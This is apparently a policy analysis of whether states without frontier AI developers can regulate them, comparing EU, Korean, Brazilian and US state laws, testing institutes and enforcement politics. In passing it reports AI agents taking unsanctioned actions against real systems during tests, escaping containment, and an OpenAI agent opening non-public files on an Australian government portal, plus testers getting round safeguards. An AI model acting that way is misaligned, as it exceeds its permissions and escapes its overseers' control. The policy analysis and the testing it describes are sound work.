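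Most armies could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much, because they had other weapons for the same purpose. Civilian injuries exposed breaches of the Mine Ban Treaty, and most former buyers joined it, which left producers with few customers. A norm on frontier AI would be harder to maintain, because a developer that held back a model could lose billions of dollars, an unsafe training run leaves no visible damage, and customers still want the product.

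In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the treaty. The treaty requires six months' notice and does not let a state leave while it is at war. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the text has no provision for suspension. More than 160 states remain parties.

The five countries had followed the norm for over a decade, and they left openly instead of cheating when a neighbour that had never joined became more threatening. A norm that a powerful producer ignores can therefore last for years among states that feel safe, then lose the members most threatened by that producer. Governments might likewise abandon limits on AI if they thought a rival was gaining a military advantage by ignoring those limits.

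### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Schwab and colleagues mapped how far norms on general-purpose AI have spread among states without a frontier developer. They covered the EU and 19 states, including Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They read the original texts of laws, guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and recorded every provision on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search on one of these subjects found nothing. They used language models to propose many of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

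The search found 101 documents containing 382 provisions. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Binding duties on developers are rarer still. Six of the mapping's 136 provisions on testing and verification are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but their detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding provision that reaches the developer. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, supports the general conclusion, describing outside certification in South Korea as voluntary for developers.

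No binding rule in force outside the EU requires developers to report serious AI incidents. Existing reporting duties mostly fall on banks, online platforms, public agencies and companies that use AI, which regulators already supervised for other reasons. Many states have also set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

These counts measure how much a jurisdiction has written, so ten weak provisions count for more than one strong one. The researchers chose the sample deliberately, and it doesn't represent the rest of the world. They also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which makes it less surprising that the EU covers them best.

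The 22% figure may understate the pressure on companies. The mapping lists no binding provisions for Japan, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update. Another expert said that chatbots on commercial websites in Chile now identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although industry first resisted. Guidance can change a product without the force of law. But a chatbot's label concerns only the finished product, and the Japanese checks apply only to companies that sell to the government.

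### South Korea and Brazil

Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea was the only jurisdiction in their sample to have legislated binding duties on general-purpose AI providers independently of the EU. The country's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and a decree in January 2026 added the details. The law requires AI companies, including developers, to assess and manage risks.

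The decree also sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. In the EU, crossing the threshold is normally enough to trigger the strictest duties for models, but in South Korea it is only one of three conditions. The model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face those duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean class.

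The difference affects most of the largest models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI estimates from May 2026 that put three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Newer models may be missing because developers often keep their training compute secret.

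CEPA reports that the maximum fine under Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about €21,000, which would not affect a large developer's choices. Officials can also order a company to fix a problem, which may matter more to it than the fine. The law also creates no channel for reporting serious AI incidents and doesn't name catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A draft notice on the most powerful models, open for comment in mid-2026, may add some reporting requirements.

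Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is closer to the European model. It sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, and it would require providers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents. The bill leaves authorities to set the deadline for those reports, which they have not yet done. The Senate approved the bill in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk rules. It was still in committee in the lower house at the end of July 2026.

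Brazil's 18 binding provisions come from three other texts, on crime, the courts and elections. One requires courts to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours. Another applies to people who distribute AI-made campaign material. Brazil has more binding law on general-purpose AI than any other state in the sample, but none of it regulates how developers build or test models.

### Few copies and many borrowed terms

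CEPA argues that the AI Act has inspired few imitators. It found that Peru had passed laws that echo the Act, although analysts doubted it could enforce them. Norway is adopting the Act itself. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws, while the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, Australia and Switzerland preferred lighter or narrower rules. Later evidence mostly supports CEPA's view. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law. Chile's bill has stalled. One expert said the government's text was closely modelled on the AI Act and that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings.

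CEPA gives several reasons why other states may not copy the EU's AI Act. The Act combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes, and even European lawyers find it hard to follow. Companies bear much of the cost of complying before they sell anything. European legislators also acted before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Finally, many governments expect AI to do more good than harm.

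The Act's ideas may nonetheless have spread to states that have not copied its text. Of the 20 jurisdictions in the mapping, 16 have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 17 define general-purpose AI or a similar concept. South Korea, Brazil, Chile and others also refer to risk levels.

Both claims can be true, but the second is weak evidence of European influence on frontier developers. Of the 52 definitions in the mapping, 27 define "generative AI" and only eight use the term "general-purpose AI". Outside South Korea, states have adopted the Act's category of high-risk systems, which includes hiring software and medical tools, but none has adopted its separate class of general-purpose models by name. The rules for that class, which apply to developers in California, have hardly spread. Some shared ideas may also have come from the OECD or the G7.

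Copying can spread a law's faults too. The EU has limited power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act on its power to regulate the single market and wrote much of it as a product-safety law. That approach suits hazards that engineers can measure, such as an overheating battery. Discrimination and damage to democratic debate are harder to measure, and they may build up from many small harms. Brazil and Kenya don't share the EU's legal limits and could protect fundamental rights more directly. A government with few technical experts may copy the European text anyway, and the public may then assume that any compliant product respects people's rights.

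Few countries have enacted copies, which has limited this damage so far. Copying the EU's rules for frontier models also poses a more practical problem, because those rules depend on an office that can question developers and on fines big enough to matter to a large company. A country that copies the duties without the office or the fines gains little beyond paperwork.

### Treaties, codes and red lines

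A common text could spare each legislature from writing its own law. Four recent texts are relevant to frontier AI, but only one is a treaty.

| Text | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Questions from other parties and talks between governments |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Nobody | Criticism at most |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Nobody in law, though 20 companies made a public promise | Poor ratings from outside groups |
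| Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | Nobody | Nothing unless states agree on bans |

Eleven non-member states, five of them Latin American and none African, helped negotiate the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Schwab and colleagues call the convention the only binding international treaty on AI, but it covers AI systems in general and mentions neither loss of control over AI nor AI help with weapons of mass destruction. It also lets each state decide how to deal with private companies. Ratifying it would not specifically require a state to make frontier developers test their models.

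The Hiroshima Process addresses frontier AI more directly because it covers "the most advanced AI systems". Schwab and colleagues consider it the first multilateral text to define its scope by what AI can do. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they study belong to its group of supporting countries. However, its code of conduct is voluntary, so developers can legally ignore it.

In the Seoul commitments, made at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in Paris. These would be similar to the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI already had. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. The timing suggests that the promise affected when they acted and perhaps whether they did. The commitments are therefore among the better examples of non-producing states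 influencing American developers without a law. However, CSIS cites a tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping its commitments and other leading developers a C or worse.

Red lines are uses or abilities of AI that nobody should ever permit. The Global Call of September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with ways to verify that developers respect them. Negotiators would find little to build on in the laws of non-producing states. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern what people do with AI and only 24 concern what a system is able to do. Only one concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks. No prohibition specifies a level of ability at which it takes effect.

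The rules with the strongest wording have the weakest enforcement. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no way to detect a breach. States also describe the same danger in incompatible ways. To prevent loss of control, an assessment framework in New South Wales includes questions about limits on self-copying and a switch that stops the system at once, India's guidelines call for a human to approve critical actions, and the EU's Code of Practice commits a developer not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so governments would have to agree on what to measure before they could agree on a ban.

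### Whether European norms reached American law

A norm would have far more force if a producing state wrote it into law. Three American states have approved laws on frontier developers that resemble the EU's rules: California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315, approved by June 2026. CSIS compared them with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. All four require developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce severe risks, though they differ on other points.

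| Subject | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Developer says whether it used them | Developer says whether it used them | Required | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, mainly through a separate law |
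| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control | Same as California | Same as California | Also manipulation on a large scale and threats to fundamental rights |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They also define a catastrophe narrowly. In California, it is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The EU rules can require a report when one person is seriously harmed.

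Two laws can look alike because one copied the other, because both copied a third text, or because their drafters faced the same problem. Some observers still treat similarity as proof of influence. In an opinion article for IAPP, the privacy lawyer Haley Fine wrote that California had "once again followed suit" after the AI Act, as it had done with privacy law. Better evidence of influence would be a legislator's statement, a note on the draft, or unusual wording that appeared in the European text first.

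The drafting record suggests that California's SB 53 had a local source. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the bill sought to implement the recommendations of a Californian working group on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom had set up that group after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would already have required safety protocols and assessments for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

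SB 1047 was also tougher than anything the EU considered. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that SB 1047 also required annual independent audits and set penalties as a share of computing costs, up to 30% for repeat violations. California therefore wrote SB 53 by scaling back its own earlier proposal.

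The later amendments mostly responded to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public reports on the risks of internal use with confidential summaries for a state office. None of these changes brought the bill closer to the EU's rules, which cover more companies and carry larger fines.

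A few details could reflect European influence. The 15-day deadline in SB 53 matches the longest deadline in the EU's Code, whereas SB 1047 allowed only 72 hours. In July 2025, a draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) would have required the state's attorney general to consider thresholds in "international standards" when updating the law's scope. Legislators later removed the power to make those updates. The matching deadline could be a coincidence, since 15 days is an ordinary period for a legal duty, and the reference to standards doesn't mention the EU.

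CSIS rejects the Brussels Effect as the likely explanation. It points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came before the AI Act was finished and supplied the compute threshold that most state bills use. EU negotiators also used the order as a benchmark, so some influence went from Washington to Brussels. Many of the same people then worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that drafted part of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report that SB 53 is based on.

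This overlap weakens the claim that California copied Brussels, but it doesn't rule out European influence. Someone who has spent months on a European draft may bring its ideas to California without citing it, and Bommasani's two roles are a plausible route for that. Proving it would require finding an idea that the Californian report took from the European work and that wasn't already common among researchers and companies.

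Much of the shared norm may have begun with AI developers before the EU and California turned it into rules. The developers' first safety policies are older than all of these laws, and CSIS finds that the state bills closest to industry practice were the ones that passed. Anthropic supported SB 53 and proposed its own framework for legislators to use. An origin in industry would also explain why developers accepted these rules more easily than SB 1047.

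New York offers clearer evidence of borrowing, though from California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 (Gluck 2025, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). According to CSIS, that version set its own limits based on the cost of computing and included smaller models that learn from larger ones. The final version, changed after California had acted, dropped both and used California's limits of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

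This evidence does not cover China. The CSIS comparison includes no Chinese law, and Schwab and colleagues leave out both producing states. In the United States, European norms can still have a modest influence through SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates international standards into its safety framework, to follow that framework, and not to make materially false statements about doing so. SB 53 does not prescribe a testing method, but if a developer chose to write a European one into its framework, California could penalise it for failing to use that method.

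## Whether a state can check what it does not make

California can penalise a developer for ignoring a testing method only if someone can tell that the developer ignored it. The EU's rules have the same weakness. The fourth premise of the argument that states need not control production simply assumes that the regulator can check what the company tells it. A state without a frontier developer starts at a disadvantage, because the engineers who know the models best work in another country.

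### Five abilities

To verify a developer's claim of compliance, a regulator has to know that a model exists, get access to it, test it, judge the developer's argument that it is safe, and notice when something goes wrong.

| Ability | Staff | Computing power | Legal power or the developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that a model exists | A few analysts | Little | Needed before release |
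| Get access at the right depth | Security staff to protect what the developer shares | Little, unless the regulator runs the model itself | Needed for anything beyond a customer's access |
| Run its own tests | Specialists in each danger, such as cyberattacks or biology | A lot, especially for AI agents | Needed for access to the model |
| Judge the developer's risk case | People who have built or tested similar models | Little | Needed to see the evidence |
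| Notice incidents | Investigators | Little | Needed for the developer's records, but not for tip-offs or the state's own logs |

Until a model is on sale, a foreign regulator mostly depends on the developer to report its existence, as the EU requires for the most advanced models. Researchers are working on ways to verify how much computing a training run used without seeing the weights. These methods could show whether a developer had understated the size of a run, but they would need access to the computers or their records.

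The access a regulator needs depends on what it wants to find out. With an ordinary customer account, it can learn how well the filters work. To learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, it needs a version of the model without filters or trained refusals, which developers do not sell. To find out whether the developer tested properly, it needs the test records and a chance to question the people who ran the tests.

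Testing takes computing power because dangerous behaviour can be rare, so a regulator may need many runs to see it. Suppose an agent attacks a computer outside its task in one run out of 200. A regulator that watches 100 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no attack (0.995 to the power of 100). It needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If each run cost $50, that would be $30,000 for one model in one setting, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests for a new version or a different set of tools.

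A risk case is the developer's written argument that a model's dangers are acceptable. Judging one takes the most experience, because a reader can confirm every figure in it and still miss a danger the developer left out. Most states have barely begun to demand independent checks. Of the 136 testing provisions Schwab and colleagues mapped, 90 allow or require self-assessment and only 30 allow an independent evaluator. Most of the provisions that call for safety tests don't say which result would count as a failure, so even a skilled inspector would have no agreed standard.

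### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long checked aircraft built abroad, and in 2019 several of them grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States, where it is built, did so. One 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down after false readings from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still saw no basis for a grounding order on 12 March, but issued one the next day.

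Grounding the 737 MAX took little technical knowledge. Nobody had yet established the cause of the second crash, but two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. Each state controls its own airspace, so Singapore could keep the MAX out even though it makes no airliners.

Letting the MAX fly again was harder, because it required judging whether Boeing's repair worked. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had relied largely on the FAA's work when it accepted the aircraft in 2017. After the crashes, it insisted on approving the design changes itself. Its engineers reviewed much more of the flight controls than just MCAS, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA, with some conditions of its own. Although it was a foreign regulator, it also got Boeing to commit to further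 improvements to the aircraft itself.

EASA owed much of this skill to Europe's aircraft industry. Its engineers certify Airbus's airliners, so they already knew flight controls of similar complexity, and manufacturers' fees fund a large part of its work. EASA had Airbus to learn from in 2017 too, but it still missed the fault because it relied on another regulator's review. Even a testing institute with good staff could miss faults in the same way if it only reads a developer's report.

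States with less expertise relied on other countries' experts. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France, where accident investigators extracted the data. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined an international panel that reviewed how the FAA had certified the MAX. When Australia lifted its ban in February 2021, it accepted the FAA's conditions for the aircraft's return. A country can therefore ban a product it cannot assess, but it then needs someone else's judgement to decide when the product is safe.

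AI regulators have a harder job than aviation regulators such as EASA in some respects. A plane crash is public and leaves wreckage, whereas a model can break into a computer without the owner noticing. EASA could also spend 22 months on one aircraft, while a frontier AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. Europe has no frontier AI company equivalent to Airbus where inspectors could learn the trade, although Mistral in Paris and DeepMind's staff in London do related work.

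### The British institute and the European AI Office

The United Kingdom and the EU have tried to build this expertise without a frontier industry of their own. The UK began by hiring testers but gave them no power over developers, while the EU established legal powers first and is still hiring.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
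| Money | £240 million in the June 2025 Spending Review | About €9 million for outside technical help, on top of its own staff |
| Pay | Most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus pension | EU pay scales |
| Access to models | By agreement with the developer | Can demand it under the AI Act |
| Power over a release | None | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| A documented result | Recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten test runs | Obtained answers to its first formal requests for information |

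The two sums are not comparable, because the first covers an organisation and the second a set of contracts. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the British figure, which would come to £80 million a year if the institute spread it evenly over the review's three years.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before their release, works with companies to make those systems safer, and informs British and allied governments. It pays a technical allowance on top of base salary, which helps it recruit people whom AI companies also want. It has no statutory mandate, so it depends on continued support from ministers as well as developers. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that housed the institute. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, as warning that such a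 reorganisation takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

Henna Virkkunen gave the AI Office's staff figures in reply to a member of the European Parliament who had asked, after the news about Mythos, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If 5 to 15 companies make systemic-risk models, the 40 safety staff amount to about three to eight per company, and they also write guidance and answer questions from Parliament. Christoph considers the office under-resourced for its task and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a European think tank, that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

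The AI Office makes up part of the difference with outside experts. The Commission appointed the 60 members of its Scientific Panel in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). They serve renewable 24-month terms and advise on which models carry systemic risk and how to evaluate them. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, co-author of one of the 2022 forecasts, among the members. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, which includes Americans, Canadians and a Chinese researcher. Most members have university posts, so the panel adds expertise but relatively few working hours.

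Contractors supply some of those hours. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has a contract to help the AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of a model. The EU is buying some of its expertise from the country whose companies it supervises. This is less of a problem because METR is independent of the developers, but such organisations usually test models under voluntary agreements. Outside evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. A contract with the AI Office could help with this only if the office used its legal power to get them more time.

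### Who was allowed to test Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos showed how differently the two approaches work when many governments want the same model at once. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and, because it is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, limited it to selected institutions that would repair weaknesses before attackers could use them. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the British institute was among the few organisations to receive both Mythos and Fable before their release. The institute had no legal right to either model, but it could offer Anthropic a team able to return useful results.

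The EU had less to offer developers and, until August, could not compel them to give it access to their models. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May. That month Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also reports that a Commission spokesperson warned that the EU would make sure to get Mythos, "if needed", once its enforcement powers began.

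Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in late May, and the two sides then spent more than three months on the terms. A source told Agence Europe that the priority was a framework for secure access on the European side (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* mentions another difficulty, which is how far Anthropic could see into EU systems while European officials used its model. A regulator that tests a model on the developer's computers may show the developer what it is looking for, and a cybersecurity agency may reveal its own weaknesses.

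Anthropic also could not give consent entirely on its own. According to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, a Bulgarian report based on CNBC's coverage, the company had told the EU that it needed permission from the US government. The US order in June then complicated the talks further.

*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners. ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the same time, according to *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (The Next Web). But a newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed, and the Commission's spokesperson confirmed that ENISA would not get it. The British institute had early access to the first Mythos but had not received 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the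 matter cited in *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard.

The AI Office's power to demand access had taken effect five weeks before ENISA's access became public. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped ENISA get access, but Washington had also eased its restrictions by then, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The case is a poor test of the AI Act because ENISA's job is to protect networks, not to decide whether Anthropic meets its legal duties. But ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so its results could still inform enforcement.

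CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wrote in June that the EU was "queuing" to see a threat to its own infrastructure. It wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate models' cyberattack abilities itself instead of depending on developers' statements. The British experience suggests that this would be necessary but not sufficient. For a time the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, so the British institute could not test them despite its skill. By 12 October it had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

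### What follows a finding

Once they have a model, the institute's testers do find serious problems. Agents took the 19 unsanctioned actions in the table above against real systems and people while the institute was measuring their abilities. The institute published them in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar failures in their own tests. So a public body in a state without a frontier developer can observe the same kind of behaviour as the companies do, and can publish without waiting for them. But the institute also had trouble containing the agents it tested, which is a reason to doubt that any regulator could easily take over such work.

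Developers have changed their products in response to the institute. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes or further training of its filters. The same month, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a way around its safeguards, which led it to restructure them. These are the companies' own accounts, and they describe repairs that improved the product for customers in many countries, which is the second level of effect. Neither company reported stopping a release or redoing a model's main training run.

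A developer has good reason to accept repairs of this kind, which take little effort and spare it embarrassment later. Nobody knows what would happen if the institute found a danger that took six months and a new training run to fix. The institute could tell ministers or the public, but it could not delay the release.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that companies show more to a body that cannot punish them, and this argument has some merit. OpenAI let the institute examine unreleased safeguards and a version of its model without the usual refusals. A company might be slower to volunteer that access to the AI Office, whose questions can lead to a fine. Legal powers guarantee a minimum of access but may discourage companies from offering more. Voluntary access can go deeper, for as long as the company and its government allow it.

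British politicians have become less comfortable with that condition. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's model, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). She did not say whether the institute had tested Grok for this, which weakens her example. A House of Commons committee later asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The government announced new plans in October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

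At the end of November Burnham still relied on requests. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Such help could matter more to a small state than any law of its own, because it would get an assessment of a model it cannot test, much as France read Ethiopia's flight recorders. The institute would still need access to the model and permission to share the results.

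The British arrangement is the usual one. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in 11 of their 20 jurisdictions, and only the AI Office can act on its findings. Like Britain's, the institutes of Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France have no enforcement powers. Governments have also been quicker to create such bodies than to require anyone to cooperate with them. Twenty-three provisions set up institutes, testing programmes or toolkits without requiring any company to undergo a test. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to send the result to a named authority.

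The mapping concludes that states outside the EU lack authority rather than capability. Its evidence that they lack authority is stronger than its evidence that they have the capability, because it records what the texts provide. A law or strategy that creates an institute is little evidence of whether the institute has anyone who could find a flaw in a risk case. Britain probably has the capability, but whether several of the others do is an open question.

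In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing a developer used and what its evaluations showed. The AI Office can already demand the documents, but to verify them it must repeat enough of the work to know whether they are true, and 40 people cannot do that for every model.

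### Incidents and the Australian portal

Neither body has a full picture of what goes wrong after or outside its tests. When a member of the British Parliament asked in March 2026 how the institute gets systematic information about incidents in critical infrastructure, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to its collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). EU law requires incident reporting, and the EU has more ways to hear of a breach. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models.

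Even so, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission lacked an overall view. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office had therefore sent both companies further questions on 6 November. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident has no effect until the developer notices it.

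Australia had no such deadline or office. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Although the system was under Australian authority, the government learned of the access from OpenAI, in September.

Australia could have discovered part of this incident without OpenAI. A portal can log which files someone opened and from which address, and ordinary security staff can read those logs without access to a frontier model. But the logs may not show that the visitor was an AI agent, let alone which model it ran on or what task it had. An Australian inquiry can examine the government's side of the incident and ask why nobody noticed, but investigators need OpenAI's records to learn what instructions the agent had, what steps it took before it reached the portal and whether it did the same elsewhere.

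## Political will when the producing state objects

If an Australian inquiry found that OpenAI had broken the law, Australia would still have to decide whether to punish an American company despite the US government's objections. The fifth premise of the case for regulating from outside is that the regulator would do so. Politicians can easily promise this, so their actions are better evidence of political will than their speeches.

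### Signs of political will

A government with political will brings its rules into force on schedule, pays for enough staff, opens cases, imposes penalties, and keeps them in place under pressure. By early December 2026, the EU had a mixed record on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| Sign | The EU's record |
|---|---|
| Rules start on schedule | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement powers a year later, both on time |
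| Enough staff | Over 40 people in the AI safety unit, fewer than outside groups want |
| Cases opened | Requests to more than 30 companies, and formal proceedings planned against two |
| Sanctions imposed | None |
| Sanctions kept under pressure | Untested |

The first three signs are weaker evidence than the last two, because a question from the AI Office places little burden on an American company and gives Washington little reason to object. A lack of fines proves nothing by itself, since companies that believe a regulator's threats will comply. A regulator knowingly letting a breach continue is a worse sign. The 20 or so companies that had apparently published no training summary will be an easy test, because anyone can see whether they publish one.

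A company judging how likely it is to be fined has to consider what the fine would cost the regulator. Suppose, with invented figures, that enforcing a duty against one developer is worth €2 billion to the EU, counting the harm it prevents and the warning to other companies, and that American tariffs in response would cost the EU €10 billion. The EU gains from enforcement only if the chance of those tariffs is below 20% (2 divided by 10). The developer can make the same calculation. If Washington threatens tariffs and Brussels thinks the threat is 30% likely to be carried out, the developer can expect to escape the fine. Raising the maximum fine would not change this, and it might make retaliation more likely.

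The EU has a reason to accept a loss in an early case, because if it backs down once, other companies will expect it to do so again. But retaliatory tariffs would fall on carmakers and wine exporters, who have no connection with AI and would complain to their own governments. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and decides on fines under the AI Act, so the same commissioners must consider both.

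### Foreign airlines and the carbon rule

The EU faced this problem in 2012, when it tried to charge foreign airlines for carbon emissions. From 1 January that year, any airline flying to or from an EU airport had to hold allowances for the emissions of the whole flight, including the part over the ocean. The penalty was €100 for each tonne without an allowance, and the EU could ban an airline from its airports as a last resort. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the rule in December 2011.

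On Bradford's account of market power, the EU was in a strong position. Airlines could not serve Paris without landing in the EU, and compliance cost them little because they received most of their allowances free. The Commission expected the price of a long-haul ticket to rise by only a few euros.

Other governments objected that the EU was taxing emissions outside its territory. In February 2012 more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, signed a declaration in Moscow that listed possible countermeasures, such as extra charges on European airlines. China forbade its airlines to take part in the EU scheme without official permission. Airbus complained that China was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars. In March, Airbus and several European airlines asked the leaders of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Spain to prevent a trade conflict.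 Much of the foreign pressure therefore reached the EU through European companies.

Nearly all airlines still reported their emissions that spring, and the ten that did not were all Chinese or Indian. The EU gave way before the first allowances were due in April 2013. On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed to suspend the rule for flights between Europe and the rest of the world. Two weeks later, President Obama signed a law that let his transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply, a power the secretary never had to use.

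The Commission attributed the suspension to progress at the UN's aviation agency, which in 2016 agreed on a weaker worldwide scheme for offsetting emissions. Defenders of the suspension can argue that the European threat made that agreement possible. The EU has since extended the exemption for long-haul flights several times, though airlines still pay for emissions from flights within Europe.

The complaint about emissions over the Atlantic resembles the complaint about European rules for training runs in California. In both cases the regulated companies supplied information before anyone asked them to do something expensive, so the AI developers' cooperation so far is weak evidence that they would accept an order that was expensive to follow.

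American officials have also come close to repeating the 2012 law. In August 2025 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, warned large technology companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to comply with European and British rules on online content might break American law. The warning did not concern AI safety, but the same reasoning could be used against a developer that gave American customers a model altered for Europe, which is how the Brussels Effect is supposed to work.

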